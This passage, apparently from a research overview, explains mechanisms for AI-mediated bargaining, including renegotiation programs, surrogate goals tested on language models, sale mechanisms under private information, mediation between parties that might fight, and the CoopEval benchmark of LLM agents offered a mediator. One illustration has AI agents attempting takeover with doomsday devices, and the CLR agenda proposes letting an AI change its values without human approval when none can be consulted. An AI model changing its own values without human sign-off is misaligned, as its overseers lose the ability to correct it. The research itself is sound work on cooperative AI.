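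To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. If the parties could agree only on a single outcome, they had a safe Pareto improvement in 7.5% of the games. Token games raised this to 9.0%, and token games with payments raised it to 46.3%. Real negotiations don't have random payoffs, so these figures are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often each would work.

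Payments also give the parties more to disagree about. In 33% of all games, the token games with payments could benefit only one party. In another 8.4%, both could gain but preferred different improvements. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method of changing what the representatives value, the parties preferred different improvements in only 0.2% of games, although that method worked in just 6.4%.

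In the ordinary version of Chicken, without Concede, payments between the parties can't help, because every outcome except a clash already has the highest total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. Row and Column agree that if both play the Dare token, they will both actually swerve and each pay 12 to whoever holds a certain security. Each then ends up with −9, as in a real clash, but the 24 that a clash would have destroyed goes to the holder.

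The parties sell the security in advance and share the proceeds. A buyer who expects each of them to dare with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, would value it at 24/36, or about 0.67. The parties keep this money whatever happens, so the arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement for them, though the buyer is making a bet. The parties might infer from the price what the buyer expects them to do, so a mediator could hold the money and keep the price secret until they have played. The buyer must also be unable to influence them. If the mediator's operator bought the security, for instance, it would profit from every clash.

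### Renegotiation through a server

Programs can also replace a harmful conflict with a milder one. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two agents, A and B, negotiating over the values of a successor agent. Both submit programs to a central server at the same time. In their programs, A demands 50% and B demands 80%. These demands are incompatible, and under the original programs B would trigger a doomsday device.

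A renegotiation program keeps the original program and adds a condition for replacing its result. A server could run two such programs in four steps.

1. Check that both programs allow renegotiation. If either doesn't, run the original programs.
2. If both do, work out what the original programs would do. If their demands are compatible, carry out that agreement.
3. If the demands clash, look for an outcome that both programs accept as a replacement and that is no worse for either party.
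4. Carry out the replacement if there is one. Otherwise, let the original result stand.

In this example, both programs accept a conflict in which each agent attempts a takeover but neither uses a doomsday device. A still demands 50% and B 80%, and the server doesn't have to judge either demand. The agents still fight, but both avoid the worst result.

The agents accept a milder conflict even though they could agree to avoid conflict altogether. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025; first posted in 2024) studies how far toward avoiding conflict each party would want to go. It proves that under mild conditions on a party's beliefs, the party does at least as well by using a renegotiation program as by using any other program. The party also does at least as well by accepting replacements up to a certain minimum.

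This minimum is the lowest payoff a party gets in any Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one that allows no further Pareto improvement. In a simple dispute over how to divide something, it is what a party gets by conceding fully. If both parties choose their programs in this way, neither gets less than its minimum.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the paper, illustrates this with a territory worth 100 to Aliceland and Bobbesia. If they can't agree how to divide it, they fight a war that does an expected 50 of damage to each. Either country can concede the whole territory and get 0, so each has a guaranteed minimum of 0.

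Suppose Aliceland accepts a replacement for war only if it gives Bobbesia no more than 0. Bobbesia then has no reason to make the talks fail, since it could do as well by conceding. But if Aliceland accepted an equal division, Bobbesia could demand the whole territory and still get 50 if the talks failed. Aliceland therefore has a good reason not to offer more than the minimum. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that the guarantee can't be raised without stronger assumptions about what the parties believe.

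The parties may still disagree about which replacement to use, so each program can list acceptable replacements, and the server picks an efficient outcome from those on both lists. If the original result is worse than the guaranteed minimum for both parties, each adds that minimum to its list, along with outcomes that are better for itself. The lists then always overlap, so the parties don't have to agree on a replacement beforehand.

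The parties still need a common rule for choosing from the overlap between their lists. The summary argues that they should be indifferent between rules, because a party that dislikes one can adjust its list to get the result it would have got under another. A mediator could announce a rule in advance. Each party must also believe that the other won't respond to a longer list by bargaining harder. That belief seems reasonable, since the other party would gain nothing by doing so.

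### How milder conflict can encourage threats

These results take the parties' original programs as given. In the Extortion game, the efficient outcomes run from (3, 3) to (6, 1), so the guaranteed minimum is 3 for Row and 1 for Column. Suppose Row commits to attacking unless Column pays, and Column refuses. Renegotiation then raises their payoffs from (2, −5) to at least (3, 1).

But if they get only this minimum, a failed threat gives Row 3, the same as Peace. Before, the threat was worth making only if Column was more than 25% likely to pay. Now any chance of payment is enough. A Row that would have stayed peaceful has a reason to threaten, and Column gets 1 instead of 3. The renegotiation is a safe Pareto improvement on the programs the parties submitted, but the prospect of it has changed which programs they submit.

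The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, where people take more risks because they are insured. It expects parties to take part in safe Pareto improvements only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It has proposed two precise versions of this condition. Under participation independence, a party makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands whether or not it expected the other side to take part. The Center regards both definitions as provisional and doesn't yet know whether the second is necessary.

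A server could test for participation independence by running Row's program against a copy of Column's program that refuses to renegotiate. If Row's program makes a smaller demand of the copy, the server could decline to renegotiate for Row. Foreknowledge independence is harder to test because the server has only the finished program. Long before writing it, Row may have raised its demand or invested in better ways to attack because it expected a bargaining failure to do little harm.

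A safe Pareto improvement doesn't make the parties' demands fair, even if it leaves them unchanged. If Row's original program would have extorted a payment from Column, the improved program does too. The mediator still needs a refusal rule to prevent extortion, and can use safe Pareto improvements to limit the damage when the parties fail to agree.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a party gives its agent so that others will threaten something the party doesn't care about. Suppose Row can destroy some of its own resources, which lowers Row's payoff by 1, just as attacking would, but doesn't harm Column. Column instructs its agent to respond to a threat to destroy these resources exactly as it would to a threat to attack.

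| Row's threat | If Column's agent pays | If Column's agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Column's servers | 6, 1 | 2, −5 |
| Burn Row's own resources | 6, 1 | 2, 3 |

Row does equally well with either threat, so it has no reason to demand more or less than before. If Column's agent refuses, Column does much better when Row carries out the harmless threat rather than the harmful one. Using the harmless threat would also make it safer for a mediator to refuse coerced terms, because Column would still get 3 when Row carried out its threat.

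Row is indifferent between the two threats, so it might still choose the attack. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, note that Column could make its agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But if Row fails to notice the surrogate goal, Column has changed how its agent responds to real threats for no benefit. Row must also believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. A mediator would likewise have to treat both threats alike, because if it refused payments only when the threat was harmless, Row would go back to threatening the servers.

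Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, using drafts from GPT-4, in which someone threatens the user. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

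The researchers compared four methods.

- The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- The second was fine-tuning, which trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- The third split the task into three separate prompts. The model first checked for a surrogate threat, then translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation.
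- The fourth was the same three-step method with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Because the prompts are separate, the model chooses its response from a prompt that contains only the ordinary threat. The fact that the real threat is harmless can't influence that choice.

The researchers mainly measured how closely a model's probability of giving in to a surrogate threat matched the original model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat. They estimated each probability from 20 responses per scenario. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

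They also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Ideally, a surrogate goal would not change behaviour in these scenarios. The three-step method changed it by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% if the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% if it didn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The researchers recommend the three-step method overall.

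These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models also tended to give in to pointless threats until the researchers told them not to. More importantly, the threats were fixed text and the models could only give in or refuse, so the experiment tested whether a model can treat two threats alike, but not whether a real opponent would notice and switch to the harmless one. In a longer negotiation, it may also be unclear which response to a surrogate threat corresponds to, say, running adverts to counter a smear campaign.

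A mediator that passes messages between the parties could do the detecting and translating itself. Column's agent would then see only ordinary threats, and Row would need to trust the mediator's translation instead of inspecting how Column trained its agent.

### Early commitments and the need for a mediator

Parties can lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement by committing to something else first. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who set a seemingly sensible rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

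The Center also thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If Column decides how to bargain before its agent adopts a surrogate goal, it may choose a more aggressive strategy because it knows that the threats its agent later faces will not harm it. An agent that already has the surrogate goal makes those decisions while treating surrogate threats as a real loss.

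The agenda includes plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to explain the risk to AI companies. It also proposes a benchmark for how well AI systems can help with the research. So far, the Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, though it calls this evidence anecdotal.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), agents can commit in stages. An agent might first hand its later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, and settle on a complete bargaining program only after learning more. A third-party server that both agents trust could tell each what the other has committed to. But an agent might choose not to look, so that its opponent can't gain by committing first. If both agents do this, they may lock in incompatible demands.

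This model drops several assumptions behind the 2024 result, including that the parties choose their programs simultaneously and can verify complicated commitments. A mediator can help make some of those assumptions true. It can accept sealed programs and open them together, so neither party gains by moving first. It can also run the programs it received, so neither party can replace its program after seeing the other's.

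As with program equilibrium, parties that can inspect each other's programs and rely on them don't need a mediator. Each program can check whether the other allows renegotiation, compare the two lists of replacements and act on the result. This approach may suit two AI agents whose developers are willing to publish their code. Rival firms or states may be unwilling to publish theirs, because a program can reveal how much its owner would concede. A mediator could run both programs and release only the outcome.

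The 2024 result also assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs. According to the summary, it should be straightforward to extend the result to parties with private information, using commitments to disclose that information under certain conditions. Without such disclosure, a server might not be able to tell whether a proposed replacement is better for both sides.

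## Finding an agreement when the parties hide what they want

A mediator that doesn't know the parties' payoffs has to ask for them, and each party may gain by lying. Suppose Row owns a block of computing time that Column wants to buy. The time is worth 0.3 to Row and 0.7 to Column, so any price in between leaves both better off. If the mediator sets the price halfway between the values they report, honest reports lead to a price of 0.5. Row could raise the price to 0.6 by claiming that the time is worth 0.5 to it, and Column could lower it to 0.4 by claiming the same. But if Row claims 0.55 and Column claims 0.45, the mediator finds no price that would benefit both, and they miss a deal that both wanted.

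### What private information costs

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied whether any sale procedure could avoid this problem. Ideally, such a procedure would meet four conditions.

1. The sale goes ahead whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
2. Each party does best by reporting its true value if it expects the other to be honest.
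3. Each party, knowing its own value, can expect not to lose by taking part.
4. No outsider puts in money.

They proved that no procedure meets all four if the parties' values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible. The theorem covers haggling and sealed bids as well as reports to a mediator, because a mediator could get the same result as any game by asking the parties for their true values and then playing each party's strategy on its behalf.

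To see why this is difficult, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Column has no reason to lie if its report affects whether it buys but not what it pays. The mediator can arrange this by charging Column the lowest value it could have reported and still bought the time, which is Row's value. For the same reason, it must pay Row the highest value Row could have reported and still sold, which is Column's value. If Row's value is 0.3 and Column's is 0.7, Column pays 0.3 and Row receives 0.7, so the mediator is 0.4 short.

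The shortfall always equals the gain from the trade, which averages 1/6 when cases with no trade count as zero. Entry fees can't cover the shortfall, because a Row that values the time at 1 never gains from selling and so wouldn't pay a fee. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other payment scheme would need less than 1/6 from outside.

Without a subsidy, the best the mediator can do is to arrange the sale only when Column's value exceeds Row's by at least 1/4. A gap of size g between the two values has density 1 − g, so the expected gains are

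∫ g(1 − g) dg from 0 to 1 = 1/6 if every worthwhile sale goes ahead, and
∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64 under the 1/4 rule.

The rule therefore achieves about 84% of the possible gains. It blocks 44% of worthwhile sales, but these are the ones that would benefit the parties least.

If the sale goes ahead, the price is the average of three numbers, the two reported values and 1/2. With reported values of 0.3 and 0.7, the price is 0.5. Both parties then do best by reporting honestly, and neither ever trades at a loss. This guarantee against loss is stricter than the third condition, which only rules out an expected loss.

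But if the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer reports 0.6, the mediator has to turn them away even though their reports show that both would gain from a sale. If it made an exception whenever the reports showed a gain, the parties would have a reason to exaggerate again. So a mediator that promises to carry out only Pareto improvements can't also promise to carry out every one it finds and still expect honest reports.

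The theorem assumes that every value in the range is possible. Suppose Row's value is either 1 or 4 and Column's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. The mediator can offer a fixed price of 2, and both will accept it in the only case where a sale helps, which is when Row's value is 1 and Column's is 3. Even a small chance of the values in between makes the theorem apply again.

How the mediator is paid also matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a broker who controls the only channel for trade and keeps the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. To maximise profit, the broker would arrange a sale only if the buyer valued the good at least 1/2 more than the seller did. The expected total gain would fall to 1/12, and the broker would keep half of it. That would leave the parties 1/24 between them, less than a third of what they could expect from a mediator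 that took nothing.

### Procedures that need less disclosure

Some procedures never ask the parties for their true values. In blind bidding, Row and Column each send the mediator a sealed bid. If Column's bid is at least as high as Row's, they trade at the average of the two bids. Otherwise, the mediator discards both without revealing them.

Myerson and Satterthwaite take the equilibrium of this game from earlier work by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson. If Row's value is r and Column's is c, then, wherever a trade is possible,

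Row asks for (2/3)r + 1/4, and
Column bids (2/3)c + 1/12.

With values of 0.4 and 0.6, Row asks for about 0.52 and Column bids about 0.48, so there is no sale. They trade only if c is at least 1/4 above r, which is the best rule again. The parties therefore do as well as they would with honest reporting, without revealing their values. But blind bidding also has worse equilibria. If Row always asks for 1 and Column always bids 0, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing its price.

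Real agreements usually cover more than a price. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) gives the examples of patent portfolios, international agreements, and labour contracts that set wages, benefits and working conditions together. With several terms, the parties can trade a concession on one for a concession on another, but they have to find the right combination.

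The parties could sign a mediocre deal first and improve it afterwards. Howard Raiffa introduced this idea in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985). In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss explains that the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask whether they can make it better. With a mediator, this could work in four steps.

1. The parties sign a deal, which becomes the baseline.
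2. Each tells the mediator in confidence which terms matter most to it.
3. The mediator proposes a replacement.
4. If both accept, the replacement takes effect. If either objects, the signed deal stands.

Suppose Row supplies data to Column. They have signed a short contract without exclusive rights, which gives each of them a payoff of 2. Row wants a longer contract, and Column wants exclusive rights.

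| | Short contract | Long contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Not exclusive** | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Exclusive** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

The mediator could propose a long, exclusive contract, which gives each party a payoff of 4. It doesn't need to know their payoffs exactly, because either party can reject a proposal that would leave it worse off than the signed deal. The parties also don't have to argue about the baseline, since both have signed it.

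The right to object doesn't make the parties honest, though. Row might turn down a good replacement in the hope of a better one, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies, with the signed deal in place of no trade. Parties that expect a second round may also hold back concessions in the first. And if Row extorted the first deal, every replacement has to give Row at least as much as that deal did, so the mediator has to apply its test for coerced terms before it accepts a signed deal as the baseline.

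The mediator still has to find the replacement. In single-text mediation, it keeps one draft and repeatedly proposes small changes, and the parties only have to say whether they accept each one. But if each party accepts only changes that benefit it, they can miss a better agreement. In the example above, a longer contract alone would leave Column with 1, and exclusive rights alone would leave Row with 1. Column would reject the first change and Row the second, so they would never reach the contract that gives each of them 4.

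The mediator could propose two changes at a time, but a longer contract may need changes to five or ten clauses at once. A contract with 40 clauses that can each take two forms has 780 pairs of changes to try and about a trillion possible versions.

Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, studied this problem in simulations. Parties that accepted only improvements got stuck, while a method based on simulated annealing came close to the highest possible total payoff. In simulated annealing, a party sometimes accepts a change that makes it worse off, with a probability such as

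e^(−loss/T),

where T starts high and gradually falls. If T is 1, the party accepts a loss of 1 about 37% of the time. By the time T has fallen to 0.25, it does so only about 2% of the time. The parties can therefore explore widely at first and become more selective later.

A mediator that carries out only Pareto improvements can use this method if it treats each draft as provisional and tests only the final one against the baseline. The final test also protects a flexible party from a stubborn one. Suppose Row sometimes accepts losses and Column never does. The draft might move to a short, exclusive contract, at (1, 5), and Column would then block every further change. But the mediator would reject this draft because it leaves Row worse off than the signed deal. Column would then get 2 from the signed deal when it could have had 4. Column can still benefit from stubbornness in a larger contract,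 where it may be able to take most of the gain and leave Row only slightly better off.

### Mediating between parties that might fight

In a conflict, the parties may hide how strong they are as well as what they want. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two parties that dispute a resource worth 1. War reduces its value to θ. Each party is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. Equally strong parties can each expect half of what a war leaves, while a strong party that fights a weak one can expect a share p of it.

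Suppose θ is 0.8, p is 0.75 and q is 0.4. War then gives each party 0.4 if they are equally strong. If only one is strong, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.2. A strong party that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from fighting, so it won't accept an equal split.

If the mediator gives strong parties more, weak parties will claim to be strong. The mediator can deter them by sometimes refusing to propose an agreement when both parties claim to be strong, which leads to war. A weak party that lied would then risk fighting a strong one and getting only 0.2.

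Hörner and colleagues compare a mediator with direct talks, in which the parties tell each other how strong they are. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, add a version without talks, in which both sides make demands and go to war if the demands are incompatible. Their formulas give the following results for this example, assuming the most peaceful equilibrium in each case.

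| | No talks | Direct talks | Confidential mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two weak parties** | Equal split | Equal split | Equal split |
| **One strong, one weak** | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 three-quarters of the time, otherwise an equal split |
| **Two strong parties** | Always war | War 83% of the time | War 62.5% of the time |
| **Overall risk of war** | 16% | 13.3% | 10% |

The mediator does better because it doesn't always tell a strong party that its opponent is weak. In direct talks, a weak party that admits its weakness to a strong one has to settle for 0.4. If it tells only the mediator, it has a one-in-four chance of getting 0.5. This makes honesty more attractive, so the mediator needs fewer wars to deter lying.

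A strong party accepts the equal split because it can't tell from the proposal whether its opponent is weak or strong. In this example, the two are equally likely when the party receives that proposal. Fighting would give it 0.6 against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one, for an average of 0.5, the same as the mediator's offer.

Hörner and colleagues' main result is that this mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator that can enforce its decisions. The best arbitrator would always give a strong party 0.575 against a weak one. Without enforcement, a strong party offered 0.575 would infer that its opponent was weak and would fight, expecting to get 0.6. The mediator instead proposes 0.6 for the strong party three-quarters of the time and 0.5 otherwise. This also averages 0.575, and the strong party is willing to accept either proposal.

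That average includes cases that are a problem for a mediator that promises to leave nobody worse off. In 12% of all disputes, the mediator persuades a strong party to accept 0.5 while knowing that the party would get 0.6 by fighting. Like the lottery over computing jobs, the arrangement passes a Pareto test before the parties learn what has happened but fails it afterwards. If the mediator had to apply the test using everything it knew, it could never offer a strong party less than 0.6 against a weak one. The risk of war would then return to 13.3%, the same as with direct talks.

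The result also requires the mediator to walk away from some disputes it could settle. Two strong parties would each get 0.5 from an equal split and only 0.4 from a war, yet the mediator has to let them fight more than half the time. Hörner and colleagues argue that without this commitment, mediation may be no better than direct talks. A human diplomat may find it hard to walk away. Software could follow the rule more reliably, but its operator would have to resist overriding it when war was imminent.

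Confidentiality helps in this model because each party's strength affects what the other can expect from a war. Hörner and colleagues, citing earlier work by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, note that if each party hides only how much a war would hurt it, a mediator that only manages information has no advantage over direct talks. The model also takes war as the baseline and gives strong parties more because they can fight, which a mediator that refuses coerced terms might not accept.

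### Whether mediation encourages arming

If talks make war less likely, they may also make it safer to prepare for war. Meirowitz and colleagues test this by letting each party secretly decide, before the dispute begins, whether to arm and become strong at a cost k. In equilibrium, each party arms with a probability that makes the benefit of arming equal to k.

Let k be 0.06 in the same example. Without talks, each party arms 40% of the time, and the risk of war is 16%. If direct talks settle some disputes between strong parties, parties arm more often, because being strong becomes more attractive while a weak party still gets 0.5 against another weak party and 0.4 against a strong one.

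The benefit of arming is 0.1 × (1 − w), where w is the probability that a strong party ends up at war. Arming costs 0.06, so w must be 0.4 in equilibrium, with or without talks. The overall risk of war is w times the probability that a party is strong, so it rises in proportion to arming. If direct talks settle one in six disputes between strong parties, arming rises to 48% and the risk of war rises to 19.2%. The talks prevent some wars between parties that have already armed, but lead to more wars overall.

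Confidential mediation has the opposite effect. It gives strong parties exactly what they could expect from fighting, the same as without talks, and it gives weak parties more. The benefit of arming falls, so arming drops to about 36% and the risk of war to about 11%. The risk is slightly higher than the 10% in the table because strong parties are more willing to fight when they are less likely to meet another strong party.

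The mediator doesn't have to try to discourage arming, which has already happened by the time it arrives. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that an institution designed to discourage arming could do no better, unless it had its own information or money. Such an institution couldn't lower a strong party's payoff any further, because that party would choose to fight.

These results hold when the cost of arming is neither too high nor too low, and in this example the proofs cover costs between 0.05 and about 0.067. The proofs also assume that each party arms in secret, so weapons can't deter anyone. But the general lesson for a mediator's designer seems sound: the same reduction in conflict can encourage or discourage arming, depending on whether the strong or the weak benefit. The same moral hazard arose when renegotiation made failed threats less harmful.

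In one laboratory experiment, mediation didn't produce the extra peace that the theory predicts. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), pairs of subjects negotiated over how to share a resource. Each subject knew only their own strength, and sent a message about it either to the other subject or to a mediator. Subjects were more honest with the mediator, but they didn't reach peaceful agreements more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the optimal programme.

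Casella and colleagues explain that the most peaceful equilibrium is very sensitive to small amounts of lying. In the example above, a strong party offered an equal split is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If 10% of weak parties claim to be strong, a strong party offered an equal split is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent. It then expects 0.502 from fighting, so it rejects every equal split. The liars lose little, but the risk of war rises sharply.

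A mediator could leave a margin for error by proposing equal splits between strong and weak parties less often. Strong parties would then have a clear reason to accept, but weak parties would have less reason to be honest, so the mediator would have to end talks without an agreement more often. This tradeoff seems worthwhile, because not every party can be expected to be perfectly honest.

### What an AI mediator could add

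Raiffa had already described a "neutral joint analyst" who would do much of this work, in a text hosted by Harvard's Program on Negotiation (PON). The analyst sometimes acts as a facilitator, mediator or arbitrator, but also uses decision analysis and game theory to help the parties find joint gains. Such people are rare and expensive, and an AI system might make the service cheap enough for ordinary contracts.

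Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes automated negotiation that finds complicated bargains in minutes. Each party has an AI system that negotiates for it, and a trusted neutral system looks for agreements using information the parties give it in confidence. For Row and Column's data contract, this might work as follows.

1. Each party's agent reads its records and asks it questions in ordinary language, such as whether it would accept a longer contract in return for exclusive rights.
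2. The agent builds an estimate of the party's payoffs and sends it to the mediator.
3. The mediator searches the possible contracts and proposes one that appears to improve on the signed deal for both.
4. Each agent checks the proposal and asks its owner about anything it is unsure of.
5. The mediator carries out the contract if both parties approve, and otherwise releases nothing but the fact that there is no deal.

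The first step could help a lot, because few people can write down a payoff for every version of a contract, but most can say which of two versions they prefer. The mediator can also test far more drafts than a human could. Software can delete what it is told, which may persuade parties to reveal information they would not give to a person who might later work for a rival. They would need evidence of the deletion, perhaps from secure hardware.

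None of this avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies however intelligent the mediator is. If Column gains by understating its value, it can mislead its own agent or choose one that will lie for it. An AI mediator can escape the theorem only if the conditions change. The mediator could rely less on what Column reports by checking its claims against evidence, such as its accounts, which it would read with Column's permission. An outsider could also subsidise the mediator. Or the parties could use the same mediator for many deals, so that Column would begin to look suspicious if it claimed a low value every time.

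We also need to know how well language models infer what people want from a negotiation. Forethought's overview gives no figures for this. A useful test would assign payoffs to each party, let models talk to the parties, and compare the models' estimates with the assigned payoffs. It should include parties that have a reason to lie, because a model that is accurate when everyone is honest could still be easy to fool.

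The accuracy a mediator needs depends on how much it must protect the parties from its own mistakes. Suppose its estimate of each party's value for the computing time may be off by up to 0.05. If it sets the price halfway between the two estimates, it can be sure that neither party loses only if the buyer's estimated value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.1. Even if everyone reported honestly, requiring that margin would block roughly 19% of worthwhile sales, though these account for less than 3% of the possible gains. If the estimates could be off by 0.2, the margin would be 0.4, which would block about 64% of worthwhile sales and lose about 35% of the gains.

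Letting each party approve the final contract reduces this danger, since a party that knows its own interests can reject a bad proposal. But people may stop reading contracts that their agents recommend, and an agent may recommend a contract because it seems agreeable, without checking whether it serves the agent's owner. If both agents and the mediator run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake in reading a clause, so approval by all three would be little better evidence than approval by one.

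## What happens when AI agents are offered a mediator

In the dataset swap, Row and Column can both gain by delegating, but only if the agents acting for them realise this. The simple learners in the 2021 Pareto Mediator experiments could try delegating many times and see what it earned them. A language model negotiating for a firm may get only one chance, so it has to work out from a description of the mediator whether to use it. *CoopEval* tests whether language models can do this, and its researchers believe they are the first to offer them a mediator.

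### Six models and four dilemmas

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They told each model to maximise its own points. They gave the actions neutral names such as "A0", so that a model couldn't recall a textbook answer. The models played four games.

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the dataset swap.
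- The public goods game was the three labs' joint project again, with a multiplier of 1.5.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, each player got that many points. Otherwise both got the lower number, plus 2 for the player who had named it and minus 2 for the other.
- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest with a second, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. Each got 10 if the first invested and the second shared, and 4 if neither did. If the first invested and the second kept the returns, the first got 0 and the second got 20.

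Each game has only one Nash equilibrium, and everyone would do better if they all cooperated. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, both players would get 5 if both named 5, but each gains by naming one less than the other, until both name 2.

Mediation had three stages.

1. Each model proposed a mediator by listing one action for every possible number of delegating players. The mediator would play that action for everyone who delegated, without knowing who they were.
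2. The models voted for all the proposals they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw settled ties.
3. Each model saw the winning design and decided whether to delegate or play for itself.

The researchers compared the mediator with three alternatives. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see how a new partner had behaved. Under contracts, players could agree to pay one another depending on their actions, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

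### How much the models cooperated

The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Average payoff with all six models equally common | Average payoff after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, including partners' own past partners** | 0.227 | – |
| **Reputation, partners' recent actions only** | 0.321 | – |
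| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, and it lost points by doing so. With a mediator, the players gained most of the points they had been missing.

The benchmark's theorem covers all of these mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation, so it can't explain why some worked so much better than others. Tewolde, one of the benchmark's lead authors, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some mechanisms are easier for a model to understand. A contract shows exactly how the payoffs change, and a mediator reduces the final choice to whether to delegate. With reputation, a model has to interpret a history and guess what it implies. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation.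 They mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism.

Contracts beat mediation overall, but nearly all of the difference comes from one game. Rescaling the benchmark's results for each game gives the following averages.

| | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **Trust game** | 0.81 | 0.78 |
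| **Traveller's dilemma** | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The public goods game is the only one with three players, and full cooperation through a mediator requires all three to delegate. If each player delegates 80% of the time, two players both delegate 64% of the time, but all three delegate only 51% of the time. A few unreliable models can therefore disrupt cooperation more in larger groups.

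The simulated selection shows what might happen if users switched to the models that earned the most. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, model i's share x_i changes according to

x_i ← x_i · e^(0.1u_i) / Σ x_j · e^(0.1u_j),

where u_i is its average payoff against the current population and the sum runs over all the models. If one model earns a point more than another, its share grows about 11% faster at each step.

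Mediation's score rises to 1.000 because the models that use mediators badly almost disappear from the population, not because any model changes or learns. GPT-4o would still score only 0.251 against the final population. The result is good news for a platform whose users can easily switch models, but it doesn't help a firm that keeps using a weak one.

### Which models gained

The averages for each model vary widely.

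| | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning** | 0.085 | 0.868 | 1.055 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.111 | 0.863 | 0.557 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning** | 0.133 | 0.853 | 1.138 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.143 | 0.760 | 0.831 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.090 | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| **GPT-4o** | −0.132 | 0.243 | 0.450 |

In each of the four games, every model did better on average with mediation than with no mechanism. This is encouraging for a mediator meant to leave nobody worse off, but the averages cover many opponents, so a model could still have done worse in particular matches.

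Some agents probably defected while the other player cooperated. Claude averaged 2.08 points in the mediated prisoner's dilemma, more than the 2 it would get if everyone always cooperated, so it must sometimes have got 3 while the other player got 0. GPT-4o averaged only 1.31 in the same game.

Contracts gave a higher overall average but spread the gains less evenly. The two versions of Gemini averaged more than full cooperation would have given them, because other players paid them. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts and 1.04 with no mechanism. The researchers say Claude can be too generous under contracts, though its results in this game varied so much between runs that the loss may be due to chance. A mediator that can't move payments between players has fewer ways to make one of them worse off.

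### Designing a mediator and using it

The benchmark's published prompts include an example of a mediator design that won a vote but isn't safe to use, because it cooperates even if only one player delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to that mediator is the same as cooperating without one, so a player that delegates gets 0 if the other defects.

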